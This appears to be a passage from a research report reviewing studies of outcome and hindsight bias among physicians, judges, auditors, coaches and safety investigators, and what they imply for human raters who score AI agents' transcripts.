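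Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, tested how knowing the outcome affects radiologists' accuracy. Twelve certified radiologists looked for lesions in 40 chest images, half of which were normal. At first they knew only that the patients had been coughing for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they viewed the same images again, unaware that they were the same. This time they read that every patient was found to have a lung tumor six months later, and which lobe it was in.

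With this information, the radiologists located more of the real lesions, but they also raised more false alarms in the lobe they had been told about and fewer elsewhere. They became no better at telling which patients had a lesion. Knowing the outcome mostly changed where they looked and what they were willing to call suspicious.

Knowing the outcome may also change what physicians see. In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023), 34 radiologists viewed mammograms with different amounts of visual noise and judged whether each contained a mass or a calcium deposit. On the noisiest images, they scored 0.60 if they had seen clear versions earlier and 0.55 if they had not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Schill and colleagues mixed several images together to make it harder to repeat an earlier answer, and they attribute the difference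 to perception. The effect is small, and the radiologists had seen a clear image rather than a report of what happened to the patient. But if the difference is perceptual, reviewers who try to ignore a result may still be unable to see the image as their colleague saw it.

A smaller experiment was more encouraging. Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, gave 16 radiologists blurred chest images. The radiologists reduced the blur until they found a nodule, then increased it until the nodule disappeared. The two blur levels differed reliably, particularly for faint nodules, as one would expect if knowing the nodule's location helped them see it. After Chen and colleagues explained hindsight bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant.

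That is a better result than Fischhoff got when he told students to disregard what they knew. However, the radiologists had already done the task once before the warning, so practice could also explain the result. The study found no significant difference between experienced and less experienced radiologists, but with 16 participants it could easily have missed one.

### Whether written cases exaggerate the effect

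Many of these findings come from short written cases, and van Sassen and colleagues acknowledge that such cases leave out much of real supervision. A supervisor in a clinic usually knows the resident and can ask them questions. A written case contains less information, so one sentence about the patient's death or recovery may stand out more.

The choice of cases probably exaggerates the average effect too. Van Sassen and Zwaan both used ambiguous cases on purpose, and Gupta's results suggest that outcomes matter most when the quality of care is debatable. The average effect would be smaller across ordinary cases, many of which are clear-cut.

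Other features of the experiments could make the effect look smaller than it is. Van Sassen's supervisors and Zwaan's physicians saw both good and bad outcomes, which may have led some of them to guess what the researchers were testing. In hospitals, as Plaum and colleagues point out, cases with poor outcomes are more likely to be investigated, so reviewers see fewer good outcomes that might alert them to the bias.

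The studies of traces and scans used real medical records, and they also found large effects. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, a review, describes a pilot study that mixed scans of interval cancers into routine screening work. Radiologists who did not know they were reviewing interval cancers classed fewer of them as positive than informed reviewers did. So the effect does not depend on invented cases, though its size in everyday reviews remains uncertain.

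Real medical files also have gaps, and a bad outcome can help a reviewer infer what is missing, whereas a written case gives every reader the same complete description. Knowing the outcome could therefore affect judgments in real reviews as much as in the experiments, with less of that effect being bias.

The artificial format is less of a problem for raters of AI work. They often do read a written record with a result attached, as the physicians in these experiments did, and they usually have no working relationship with whoever produced it. The bigger difference is length. Plaum's participants could get through six cases in about half an hour, while a single agent run's transcript can be much longer than any of them. A long transcript gives a rater who already knows about the failure many more steps to find fault with, so the effect could well be larger there, but these medical studies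 can't confirm it.

### The missing comparison with laypeople

The participants in these experiments were all health professionals, so the results show that medical expertise does not make people immune to outcome bias. Without laypeople for comparison, the experiments cannot show whether expertise reduces the bias. Laypeople might have reacted even more strongly to the same cases.

The online participants in the heart-operation study by Aiyer and colleagues are not a fair comparison, because they read a different case and used a different scale. Lea and colleagues' work with patient-safety investigators comes closer.

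## How judges, auditors and sports evaluators respond to results

Judges, audit supervisors and sports coaches also evaluate decisions after learning how they turned out, and parts of their work are closer to AI oversight than a hospital review is. A judge ruling on a police search applies a written standard to a record of what someone knew at the time, much as a rater applies instructions to a transcript. An audit supervisor rates a junior colleague's decision to investigate something suspicious, sometimes after the investigation has found nothing wrong. In sport, success or failure often depends on luck, and coaches' ratings can affect careers.

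### Judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias. In the hindsight task, judges learned how an appeal had ended and then said which outcome they would have expected. Knowing the outcome significantly affected their answers. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of the five errors, but hindsight bias was not one of them.

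This is weaker evidence of a mistake than it may seem, because an appeal court's decision is fair evidence of how appeal courts view such cases, especially for a judge who was unsure about the law. Hedden's defense of hindsight applies well to this task. The judges were also making a prediction rather than rating anyone's decision, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about outcome bias.

The same three researchers later studied a task much closer to rating. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011), they asked 900 state and federal judges to rule on whether the police had probable cause for a search, meaning good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. Judges decide this either before a search, when the police apply for a warrant and nobody knows what they will find, or afterwards, when the police have searched without a warrant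 and want to use what they found in court. In the second case the judge knows the result, but the legal standard is the same.

In three experiments, judges ruled similarly on whether a police search was lawful, whether or not they knew what it had found. This is surprising, because judges who know that the police found something incriminating have a motive to call the search lawful, since ruling against it could let a guilty person go free.

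Legal rules and experience may both have contributed. American courts hold that what a search turns up cannot justify it, so judges must consider only what the police knew beforehand. Judges can also compare the facts with earlier rulings on tip-offs, suspicious smells and nervous drivers, so they may rely less on a vague impression of how promising the search looked. And judges who issue warrants are used to making the same decision without knowing the result. The experiments can't show which of these mattered most. A yes-or-no ruling is also a coarse measure, since a judge may become more convinced that a search was justified without changing the ruling.

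Expertise does not always protect judges from outcome bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), as summarized in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that judges who knew harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent. Negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen, and judges have to estimate this when they already know about the harm. The harm might still be fair evidence of how dangerous the situation was.

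Legal training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why the search rulings stayed steady. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin calls courts' general approach to results "scattershot." The search rulings are a reason to try giving AI raters specific rules about what counts, backed by decided examples. Simply telling people to ignore the result is a much weaker measure, and it did little for Fischhoff's students.

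### Auditors

Professional standards require auditors to be skeptical when they check companies' accounts. If some figures don't fit together, an auditor should investigate, even though the explanation is usually innocent. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested whether supervisors give staff credit for an investigation that finds nothing. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the test in a paper with the same title and also tried out a remedy.

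One study used a case in which a junior auditor called Sam notices that a division's revenue has risen by about 7% while its workforce and production space have each shrunk by about 20%. Sam makes inquiries, collects more evidence and goes well over budget, and learns that the division has moved some operations overseas. In one version of the case the accounts are still correct, while in the other the overseas operation has been recording revenue too early, which is a significant misstatement.

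The participants were audit seniors, who supervise junior staff. They rated Sam's overall performance on a scale from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to 5 (above expectations). The 2016 study had 96 participants from one international firm, and the replication had 89 from two of the eight largest firms.

| Study and condition | Misstatement found | Nothing found | Outcome effect |
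|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Sam kept the supervisor informed | 3.18 | 1.69 | 1.49 |
| 2019, no explanation in the budget file | 3.17 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 2019, explanation in the budget file | 3.35 | 1.67 | 1.68 |

The outcome effect in 2019 was large, at nearly one standard deviation. It was no smaller than in 2016, even though the 2019 participants had written an average of eight staff evaluations, compared with three for the 2016 participants. This gives some reason to doubt that practice in evaluating people removes the effect by itself. However, the two groups came from different firms, and the 2019 group averaged only about four years in auditing, so the result may not hold for senior partners.

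The remedy in 2019 was a note in the budget file explaining what Sam had noticed, which professional standards applied and why the extra tests were necessary. The note made practically no difference to the ratings (see table). Supervisors who read it after a search that found nothing were slightly more inclined to call the extra hours a "normal cost" instead of "lost time," but this difference was borderline. About a fifth of the participants misremembered whether they had seen an explanation. This may have hidden a small benefit, but probably not a large one, because excluding people who failed these checks didn't change the conclusions.

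In the 2016 study, consulting a superior improved Sam's ratings but left the outcome effect largely intact. Tammie Schaefer, who worked on both studies, reports that supervisors gave less credit for extra work that found nothing, even when they had approved it.

The result could justify very little of this. Whether the accounts contained an error depended on the client, and Sam noticed the same warning sign and responded the same way in both versions. Finding the error might suggest that Sam's extra tests were well designed, while a supervisor might wonder whether tests that found nothing had missed something. The question also covered "overall performance," so some supervisors may have deliberately given credit for the discovery. That could be defensible when awarding bonuses, but it is a poor way to judge whether Sam was right to investigate.

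Reviewers of AI systems face the same choice after a false alarm. Suppose an AI agent that pays invoices holds back a payment because the supplier's bank details changed the day before, and a reviewer then learns that the supplier had just switched banks. If the reviewer marks the agent down and the score goes into training, the agent will be less likely to stop the next suspicious payment. The same can happen to a human overseer who halts a deployment for a good reason and finds nothing wrong.

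These audit ratings could discourage checking. Suppose one justified check in ten finds a misstatement. With the overall 2019 average ratings of 3.26 for finding a misstatement and 1.65 for finding nothing, an auditor who always checks would average about 1.8. If a colleague ignores the warning signs, stays within budget and gets a 2, he is rated higher as long as nobody discovers what he missed. Checking would earn a higher average rating than his only if the chance of finding a misstatement were above about 22%.

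However, the argument depends on the colleague's 2, which is invented. Neither study included a staff member who saw the warning sign and did nothing, so they don't show whether checking is rated worse than not checking. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that supervisors penalize checking at all. In two experiments with practicing auditors, they separated the effects of the skeptical action, its result and the extra cost. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalize those who found nothing, even when they went over budget.

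The table fits their interpretation, since supervisors rated Sam well above "met expectations" even when the search found nothing. They still rewarded justified checks that found nothing, but less than those that found something. This may be less reassuring for AI training than for auditors. In a preference comparison, a rater might see two runs on the same harmless invoice, one that held back the payment and one that paid at once. If the rater knows the invoice was harmless, the cautious run may lose because its caution only delayed the payment.

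A single false alarm is weak evidence of an agent's judgment, but results become fair evidence when a reviewer looks at many alarms together. If an agent has raised a hundred alarms and all were false, it may well be too quick to raise them, though even that depends on how much harm a missed problem would do.

Staff notice how supervisors treat checks that find nothing, and auditors in the 2016 study expected the result to influence their superiors. But in three experiments described by NC State (2021), Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that rewarding a justified but fruitless check could make auditors less skeptical on later tasks. Auditors treated the reward as an unexpectedly good result and then avoided the risk of another costly check. Consistent rewards, however, made them more skeptical.

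The same researchers then looked for supervisors who do reward such checks. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* reports that 127 auditors with 3 to 10 years of experience rated a junior whose well-founded suspicion had led to a search that found nothing. Three of 19 possible factors were strongly associated with higher ratings: tending to suspend judgment, having been rewarded for one's own skepticism, and having worked where junior and senior staff consulted each other. But every auditor rated a search that found nothing, so the study can't show whether those who gave higher ratings were less influenced by results or just more generous.

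*A Matter of Perspective*, a conference paper, reports one remedy that did work. Supervising auditors who were prompted to put themselves in the junior's position before the review were about equally likely to rate proper skepticism "above expectations" whether or not it had found a misstatement. The prompt changed how supervisors approached the evaluation, while the budget note only gave them more to read. The prompt would be worth trying with AI raters, though they may find it harder to take the perspective of an AI agent than supervisors do to take that of a junior colleague whose job they once did.

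### Football and basketball

All the audit evidence comes from invented cases in which the supervisor had nothing at stake, whereas sports records cover real decisions by people who evaluate performance for a living. But winners usually did play better, so researchers have to find results that depended almost entirely on chance.

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the goalpost, where a tiny difference in the ball's path decides whether it goes in. They compared shots that went in with shots from similar places on the pitch that did not. In an article for The Conversation, they report that more than 13,000 shots hit a post.

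Players who scored off the post performed no better on average than those who did not, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). Yet they got significantly more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them higher. These benefits were largest when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was up and coming.

The extra benefit for newer players is what we would expect if evaluators treat luck as evidence, since they know less about those players. But a bounce off the post should hardly change their opinion of anyone. A fan's rating is harder to call a mistake than a manager's choice of players, because the fan may be rating how much a player contributed to the score, and a lucky goal counts as much as any other.

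In *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance* (2019), Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez looked for the same bias in ratings of players whose matches ended in a penalty shoot-out. They argue that shoot-outs allow a fairer test than ordinary wins and losses. A shoot-out comes after the match, so an evaluator should learn little from its result about how someone played before it. They present the ratings as evidence of outcome bias outside the laboratory.

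Narrow wins and losses provide a similar test, since a team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches gave sharply lower ratings after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was greater when coaches relied on less complete objective measures of performance. This supports giving AI raters fuller records of the work, although the coaches showed the bias despite working directly with their players.

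*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to revise their own strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow or expected. The sample covered more than 20,000 NBA games, according to *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the researchers. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. An earlier working paper (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) reported the same pattern among professional football coaches.

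The clearest evidence of outcome bias in coaches comes from the opposing team's free throws, because these shots are unopposed and a coach can do nothing about them. A narrow loss, by contrast, might still expose a weakness that a coach ought to fix. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reports that coaches were half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up when opponents made 80% of their free throws than when they made 70%. The effect is small, but the opponents' accuracy gave coaches no good reason to change anything.

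Coaches may also change a line-up because owners and fans expect them to respond to a defeat. That would be sensible for a coach who wants to keep his job, even if he privately thinks the team was unlucky. But the economists estimate that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season, according to their university, BYU, which also reports that no coach in the sample was immune.

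A colleague's results can also affect how someone is evaluated. Brox and Lechner (2024), in *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations*, found that how well a footballer's teammates shoot affects managers' decisions about that footballer, even after accounting for good players' tendency to play together. Raters reviewing teams of AI agents could make the same mistake, for instance by marking down one agent's good plan because another agent botched the last step.

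## Whether experts show less outcome bias than novices

Most of the physicians, auditors and coaches responded to results despite their experience, but novices might have responded even more. Testing this requires giving both groups the same cases with different results and comparing how much their ratings change. Few researchers have done this for outcome bias. They have studied hindsight bias far more, but two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) disagree about whether expertise reduces it.

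### Pooled studies of hindsight bias

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average effect of r = .17, which they called small (r is a correlation, and 0 means no effect). They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision in the most favorable conditions and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in the least favorable. Familiarity with the task was one factor in the size of the bias. The more experience people had with a task, the smaller their bias, as Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) put it in *Hindsight Bias*.

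*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average of d = 0.39, which means that roughly 65% of people who know a result give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. This is close to the earlier average, since an r of .17 converts to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are the same size. But this time expertise made no difference, according to Roese and Vohs's (2012) review, *Hindsight Bias*.

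Christensen-Szalanski and Willham defined expertise as familiarity with the experimental task, while Guilbault and colleagues defined it by whether the task belonged to the participant's profession. Roese and Vohs call the second definition "tighter." Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* that it is still broad, since it counted physicians as experts on any task about clinical diagnosis, even though some physicians rarely diagnose anyone. If practice at the particular judgment protects people, a measure based on occupation could easily miss the effect. That would explain the disagreement, though nobody seems to have tested it by recoding the same studies under both definitions.

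Roese and Vohs also say that the later analysis used a larger sample of studies. By the published counts, it used a smaller one (95 studies, against 122 in the earlier analysis), although the teams may have counted differently, since one paper can contain several experiments.

Both findings about expertise may also be confounded, because much of the comparison in a meta-analysis is between different sets of studies, and studies of experts may differ from studies of novices in more than expertise. Both teams found that almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, can produce especially large effects. If the novices mostly answered almanac questions and the experts mostly read case histories, the experts would look less biased even if their expertise had no effect.

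Expertise may still help despite the later result. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) warn in *Hindsight Bias* that research on individual differences in the bias has had problems with small samples and unreliable measures, both of which can hide a real difference.

No newer meta-analysis appears to settle the question. Weber and colleagues still cite the one from 2004 and call the question of how expertise affects the bias "largely unanswered." Individual experiments have found effects in both directions. In *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016), Knoll and Arkes found that expertise made hindsight bias worse.

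### Forensic professionals and students

Weber and colleagues compared 52 first-year psychology students with 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who regularly worked with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had served a prison sentence for murdering his mother and whose risk of further violence seemed rather low. They rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release on a scale from 0 to 100.

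One randomly chosen group of participants read nothing about what happened next. A second group read that the person assessed went on to commit a violent offense. A third group read the same thing, with an instruction to ignore it because nobody could have known it at the time of the assessment.

| Average risk rating | No outcome | New offense | New offense, told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
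| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Forensic professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

After adjusting for gender, Weber and colleagues estimated that knowing about the offense raised the students' ratings by 22.2 points and the professionals' by 5.0. Only the students' increase was statistically significant, so they concluded that the students showed hindsight bias and the professionals did not.

However, they analyzed the two groups separately and did not report a test of whether the groups differed from each other. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups differ only by chance. The published standard errors make it possible to run a rough version of the missing test. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next, and here it was 6.0 points for the students and 7.6 for the professionals. The standard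 error of the difference between two independent estimates is:

√(6.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 9.7

The difference between the two groups is 22.2 − 5.0 = 17.2 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. If the groups were equally biased, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p ≈ .08), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 36 points, so the professionals could have been far less biased than the students or no less biased at all.

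The study therefore suggests, but does not establish, that expertise protects people from outcome bias. Weber and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The main problem is the small sample, with only 13 to 22 people in each combination of group and condition. A study about two and a half times as large would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points.

Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to forensic work alone, because the professionals were also older and better educated than the students. Almost four fifths of the students were under 26, and almost none had a degree. The professionals were also more likely to know about cognitive bias in forensic work (85%, compared with 37% of the students). Their experience varied a lot. About half had worked for six years or less, and only 19 of the 49 had a formal specialization in forensics.

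Some of the students' increase may also have been reasonable. They had little information about the man, and a new violent offense is a sign that he was more dangerous than he seemed. Professionals who were confident in their first assessment would have had less reason to change it. But many of them would have had little basis for confidence, because professionals who read no outcome gave the same man ratings from 5 to 90.

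The one-sentence instruction to ignore the offense seems to have helped the students. Those who received it gave ratings about 15 points lower than those who read about the offense without it. By a rough calculation from the published averages, chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. Their remaining increase of 5.9 points was about the same as the professionals' increase without any instruction, so the instruction may have helped the students as much as professional training helped the experts.

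This result is better than Fischhoff's when he told students to disregard the outcome, and better than the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues would suggest, since attempts to reduce hindsight bias did not produce smaller effects there. One possible reason is that the students didn't know whether to use the information until they read the instruction. Forensic professionals, who are used to assessing risk as it stood on a given date, may not have needed the instruction. In that case, part of what looks like resistance to bias is knowledge of the rules, which is much easier to teach. The students may also have moved the slider to where they thought the researchers wanted it. And because there were so few students, an effect of as much as 18 points could have remained after the instruction.

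### Psychiatrists with and without forensic practice

A comparison of students with professionals can't separate domain expertise from evaluation expertise. *Hindsight Bias Among Psychiatrists* (LeBourgeois, Pinals and colleagues, 2007) came closer to separating them by comparing two groups of psychiatrists. Of the 235 participants, 116 belonged to the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, a professional organization for forensic psychiatry, and 119 belonged only to the general American Psychiatric Association. The groups were similar in years since training, but the typical academy member spent 20% of their working time on forensic cases, while the typical non-member spent none.

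Each psychiatrist reviewed two invented cases. In one, a 34-year-old man came to an emergency room with suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist sent him home with an appointment in a week. In the other, a 20-year-old man entered the hospital with thoughts of killing someone, and after 12 days his psychiatrist let him leave at his own request. Half the reviewers learned beforehand that the first man shot himself two days later and the second stabbed someone to death five days later. All the reviewers rated each patient's risk at the time of release on a scale from 1 to 7 and said whether the care met the professional standard.

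| Judgment | Psychiatrists | Outcome unknown | Outcome known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | General | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Suicide risk | Forensic | 4.5 | 4.8 | +0.3 |
| Violence risk | General | 3.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Violence risk | Forensic | 3.8 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| Care met the standard, suicide case | General | 61.4% | 45.9% | −15.5 points |
| Care met the standard, suicide case | Forensic | 56.7% | 52.8% | −3.9 points |
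| Care met the standard, violence case | General | 84.2% | 70.0% | −14.2 points |
| Care met the standard, violence case | Forensic | 63.8% | 63.5% | −0.3 points |

LeBourgeois and colleagues did test whether the two groups reacted differently. They found a difference for suicide risk (p = .010) but did not detect one for violence risk. The suicide-risk result is the best statistical evidence in any of these comparisons that evaluation expertise protects people from hindsight bias.

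In the suicide study, though, psychiatrists who knew about the death gave similar risk ratings whether or not they did forensic work (4.8 and 5.0). Knowing the outcome made less difference to the forensic psychiatrists' ratings mostly because those who did not know about the death already saw more risk than their non-forensic colleagues did (4.5 against 4.0). They may have recognized a real danger that their colleagues missed, and so had less to learn from the suicide, or they may just be warier of suicidal patients in general. Under either explanation, they were not resisting the influence of the known outcome.

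The question about the standard of care is closer to what a rater of AI work does, because the psychiatrists had to judge a colleague's decision. The forensic psychiatrists' answers to it hardly changed with the outcome in either case, while approval among the general psychiatrists fell by about 15 points. But yes-or-no answers carry less information than ratings, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The gap between the two groups' reactions was about 12 points in the suicide case and 14 in the violence case, with standard errors of 12 to 13 points, so chance could easily explain this encouraging pattern.

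One of the researchers, Paul Appelbaum, said in Psychiatric News' *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity* that familiarity with forensic work "seems to neutralize" the influence of the outcome. That claim is stronger than the data allow. Psychiatrists choose whether to join the academy, and those who do may have been more careful about hindsight to begin with. Appelbaum also advised psychiatrists without forensic training to get some, along with supervised experience, before acting as expert witnesses, which is sensible even if the benefit turns out to be smaller than he suggests.

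The study also suggests that instructions may not be enough to prevent outcome bias. LeBourgeois and colleagues reminded all the psychiatrists to judge only from the hospital chart, but the general psychiatrists still estimated suicide risk a full point higher when they knew about the death. Unlike the instruction in the Swiss and German study by Weber and colleagues, the reminder did not mention the outcome or explain why it should not count.

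### Patient-safety investigators

Hospital accident investigators are perhaps the closest equivalent to people who review an AI agent's failures. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave three accident reports to 212 people: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 patient safety experts. To qualify as experts, participants needed to have completed at least ten investigations, trained in safety or investigation, and held a job in the field. Thirty of the experts had a clinical background.

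The reports covered a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose of medicine, and each included the findings of an investigation. Lea and colleagues varied only what happened to the patient, who came to little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Each participant saw three reports, one with each outcome. They rated how responsible the staff were for causing the accident, from 1 to 5, and chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of them punitive, for preventing another accident.

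The experts blamed the staff less. After adjustment for other differences, the average responsibility rating was 2.82 among experts with a clinical background, 2.66 among experts without one, 3.39 among healthcare staff and 3.67 among the public. Across all participants, the rating was 0.26 points higher when the patient died than when the patient suffered little or no harm.

It is tempting to read the lower ratings as a sign that expertise reduces outcome bias, and Lea and colleagues report that the experts showed the bias to a lesser extent. But an average rating measures harshness, not the outcome effect. To show that experts are less sensitive to outcomes, their ratings would have to change less between a good ending and a bad one. The punitive recommendations allow that comparison:

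| Share choosing a punitive recommendation | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death | Rise from least harm to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 points |
| Healthcare staff | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% | 12.7 points |
| Patient-safety experts | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% | 9.8 points |

The experts were less punitive than the public whatever happened to the patient, but a death increased both groups' use of punishment by about the same absolute amount. The relative increase was larger for the experts, at two thirds compared with about a third for the public. The healthcare staff, who know hospitals well but do not specialize in investigating accidents, had the largest increase in both absolute and relative terms.

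These figures also do not show that experts are as sensitive to the outcome as the public. Among the experts, the rise from 14.6% to 24.4% is a difference of four people. A rough calculation suggests that the true rise among experts could be about 20 percentage points larger or smaller than the public's. The statistical models that Lea and colleagues describe include the outcome and the participant's group as separate factors. Such models can show that experts are more lenient and that deaths attract more blame, but they would need an interaction term between the two factors to show whether a death affects experts less.

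By contrast, most of the outcome effect in this study was almost certainly a mistake. Participants already had the findings of an investigation and were judging who had caused an accident that was the same whether or not the patient survived. They were also choosing ways to prevent another accident, so a wish to see someone punished for a death was no reason to choose differently.

In the violence case, forensic psychiatrists who did not know the outcome were harsher than general psychiatrists, with 63.8% approving of the care compared with 84.2%. Knowing about the killing barely changed the forensic psychiatrists' verdicts. The safety experts, by contrast, were more lenient than the public, and knowing the outcome did change their recommendations.

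### From hindsight bias to outcome bias

Weber and colleagues asked only about risk, so their study concerns hindsight bias, as do the two meta-analyses. Only Lea and colleagues, and LeBourgeois and colleagues in their standard-of-care question, compared how experts and others evaluate someone's conduct after different outcomes. Whether the larger body of research on hindsight bias is useful for choosing raters depends on how closely that bias is connected to outcome bias.

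Hindsight bias and outcome bias are related. Blank, Musch and Pohl explain that hindsight bias makes the consequences of a decision seem more foreseeable than they were, which makes the person who decided seem more responsible. This is the first of two ways Baron and Hershey described in which a result can affect a rating. A result can also change the rating directly, as it did in their roulette experiment, where everyone knew the odds. Expertise that reduces hindsight bias does not by itself prevent this direct effect.

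Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failed test lowers a novice's rating of an agent's work by 1.2 points, 0.6 because the failure now seems to have been likely (hindsight bias) and 0.6 as a direct reaction to the failure. An expert with half the hindsight bias but the same direct reaction would still lower the rating by 0.9 points, so the outcome effect would be only 25% smaller.

In the accident study, participants held the staff more responsible when the patient died than when the patient escaped harm, but rated the accident as almost equally avoidable in both cases, about 4 out of 5. The extra blame after a death therefore does not seem to come from a belief that the accident had been easier to avoid. However, avoidability is not quite the same as foreseeability, and the high ratings may reflect hindsight, since everyone knew that an accident had happened.

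Hindsight bias also takes several forms, and expertise may affect them differently. Roese and Vohs distinguish between misremembering one's own earlier prediction, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. They suggest that expertise may reduce misremembering but strengthen the belief that one could have foreseen the event. If so, these effects could cancel out in an average across studies of all three forms, making expertise appear to have no effect.

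The best-controlled experiment they discuss, by Gray, Beilock and Carr in 2007, concerns the first form. Expert and novice baseball players swung real bats at a simulated ball and predicted where each hit would land. After seeing where it went, they tried to recall their prediction. The experts' memories shifted less towards the actual result than the novices' did. This is good evidence that experts can remember their own forecasts better, but it doesn't apply to a rater who sees the test results at the top of an agent's transcript before making any forecast.

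## Why expertise helps in some tasks and fails in others

### Fewer gaps for the result to fill

The expert batters' better memory for their own predictions fits a model of hindsight bias called RAFT (Reconstruction After Feedback with Take The Best). Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) proposed it for cases where someone chooses between two options, learns which was right, and later tries to recall the original choice. In the model, people who have forgotten their choice work it out again, but learning the right answer has already changed some of their beliefs about the options.

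The model assumes that people choose between two options by using cues, which are features that help to predict the answer. They start with the cue they trust most. If one option has that feature and the other doesn't, or they don't know whether it does, they choose the option that has it and stop looking. Otherwise they go to the next cue, and if no cue separates the options, they guess.

Suppose a novice and an expert programmer each predict which of two bug fixes, A or B, will pass its tests. A plus means the fix has the feature, a minus means it doesn't, and a question mark means the programmer doesn't know.

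| Cue, most trusted first | Novice before the result | Novice after the result | Expert before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles empty files | A ?, B ? | A ?, B ? | A +, B + |
| Author ran the code | A ?, B − | A +, B − | A −, B − |
| Changes only a few lines | A −, B + | A −, B + | A −, B + |
| Choice | B | A | B |

Both programmers pick B, but A passes and B fails. A month later the novice can't remember her prediction, so she goes through the cues again. Fixes that pass have usually come from people who ran their code, so she now assumes that A's author did. Her second cue therefore favors A, and she concludes that she predicted A all along. The expert already knew that neither author had run the code, so he has no missing cue to infer from the result and arrives at B again.

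The novice's new belief is false here, but filling gaps this way is often useful. In one experiment that Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage reanalyzed, about two thirds of the facts people updated were correct. The three researchers therefore see hindsight bias as a side effect of learning, and Hedden takes a similar view on philosophical grounds.

To see how knowledge affects the bias, Hertwig and colleagues simulated people who judged which of two German cities was larger, using eight cues such as whether a city had a top-division football team. They measured the bias as a share of the largest possible improvement:

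hindsight bias = (accuracy of recalled answers − accuracy of original answers) ÷ (100% − accuracy of original answers)

Someone who got 60% right but later remembered getting 70% right would have a bias of 25%. Simulated people who knew 30% of the facts had a bias of 34%, while those who knew 90% had a bias of 5%. The less knowledgeable group checked an average of 5.7 cues before choosing, compared with 3.5 for the more knowledgeable group, so the result had more chances to alter a cue that came before the deciding one. The pattern was almost the same when the simulated people added up all their cues instead of stopping at the first useful one.

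The gap between 34% and 5% is probably larger than it would be among real people. When the researchers asked 19 Munich students for the same facts about the cities, even the least knowledgeable student gave an answer for 70% of the facts. The bias fell in a straight line as knowledge rose, so that student's bias would be about 15%.

In the simulations, false knowledge also reduced the bias, which fell from 15.2% when 5% of the facts people held were wrong to 9.7% when 35% were wrong. Part of this came from peculiarities of the city data, and a modified simulation halved the effect. But the reasoning applies generally, because a false belief fills a gap in knowledge as well as a true one does. A rater who hardly reacts to results may therefore understand the work very well or may be confident in false beliefs.

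There is less evidence from real people. In one experiment, participants learned some facts about a dozen invented insurance applicants, judged which of two had higher blood pressure, and later tried to recall their answers. Among those who had learned the correct answers, participants with more knowledge tended to show less bias, but the correlation was only −.15. Experts may also have less need to reconstruct their earlier judgments because they remember more of them. Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which psychology researchers recalled 33% of their earlier estimates exactly, compared with 19% for second-year students.

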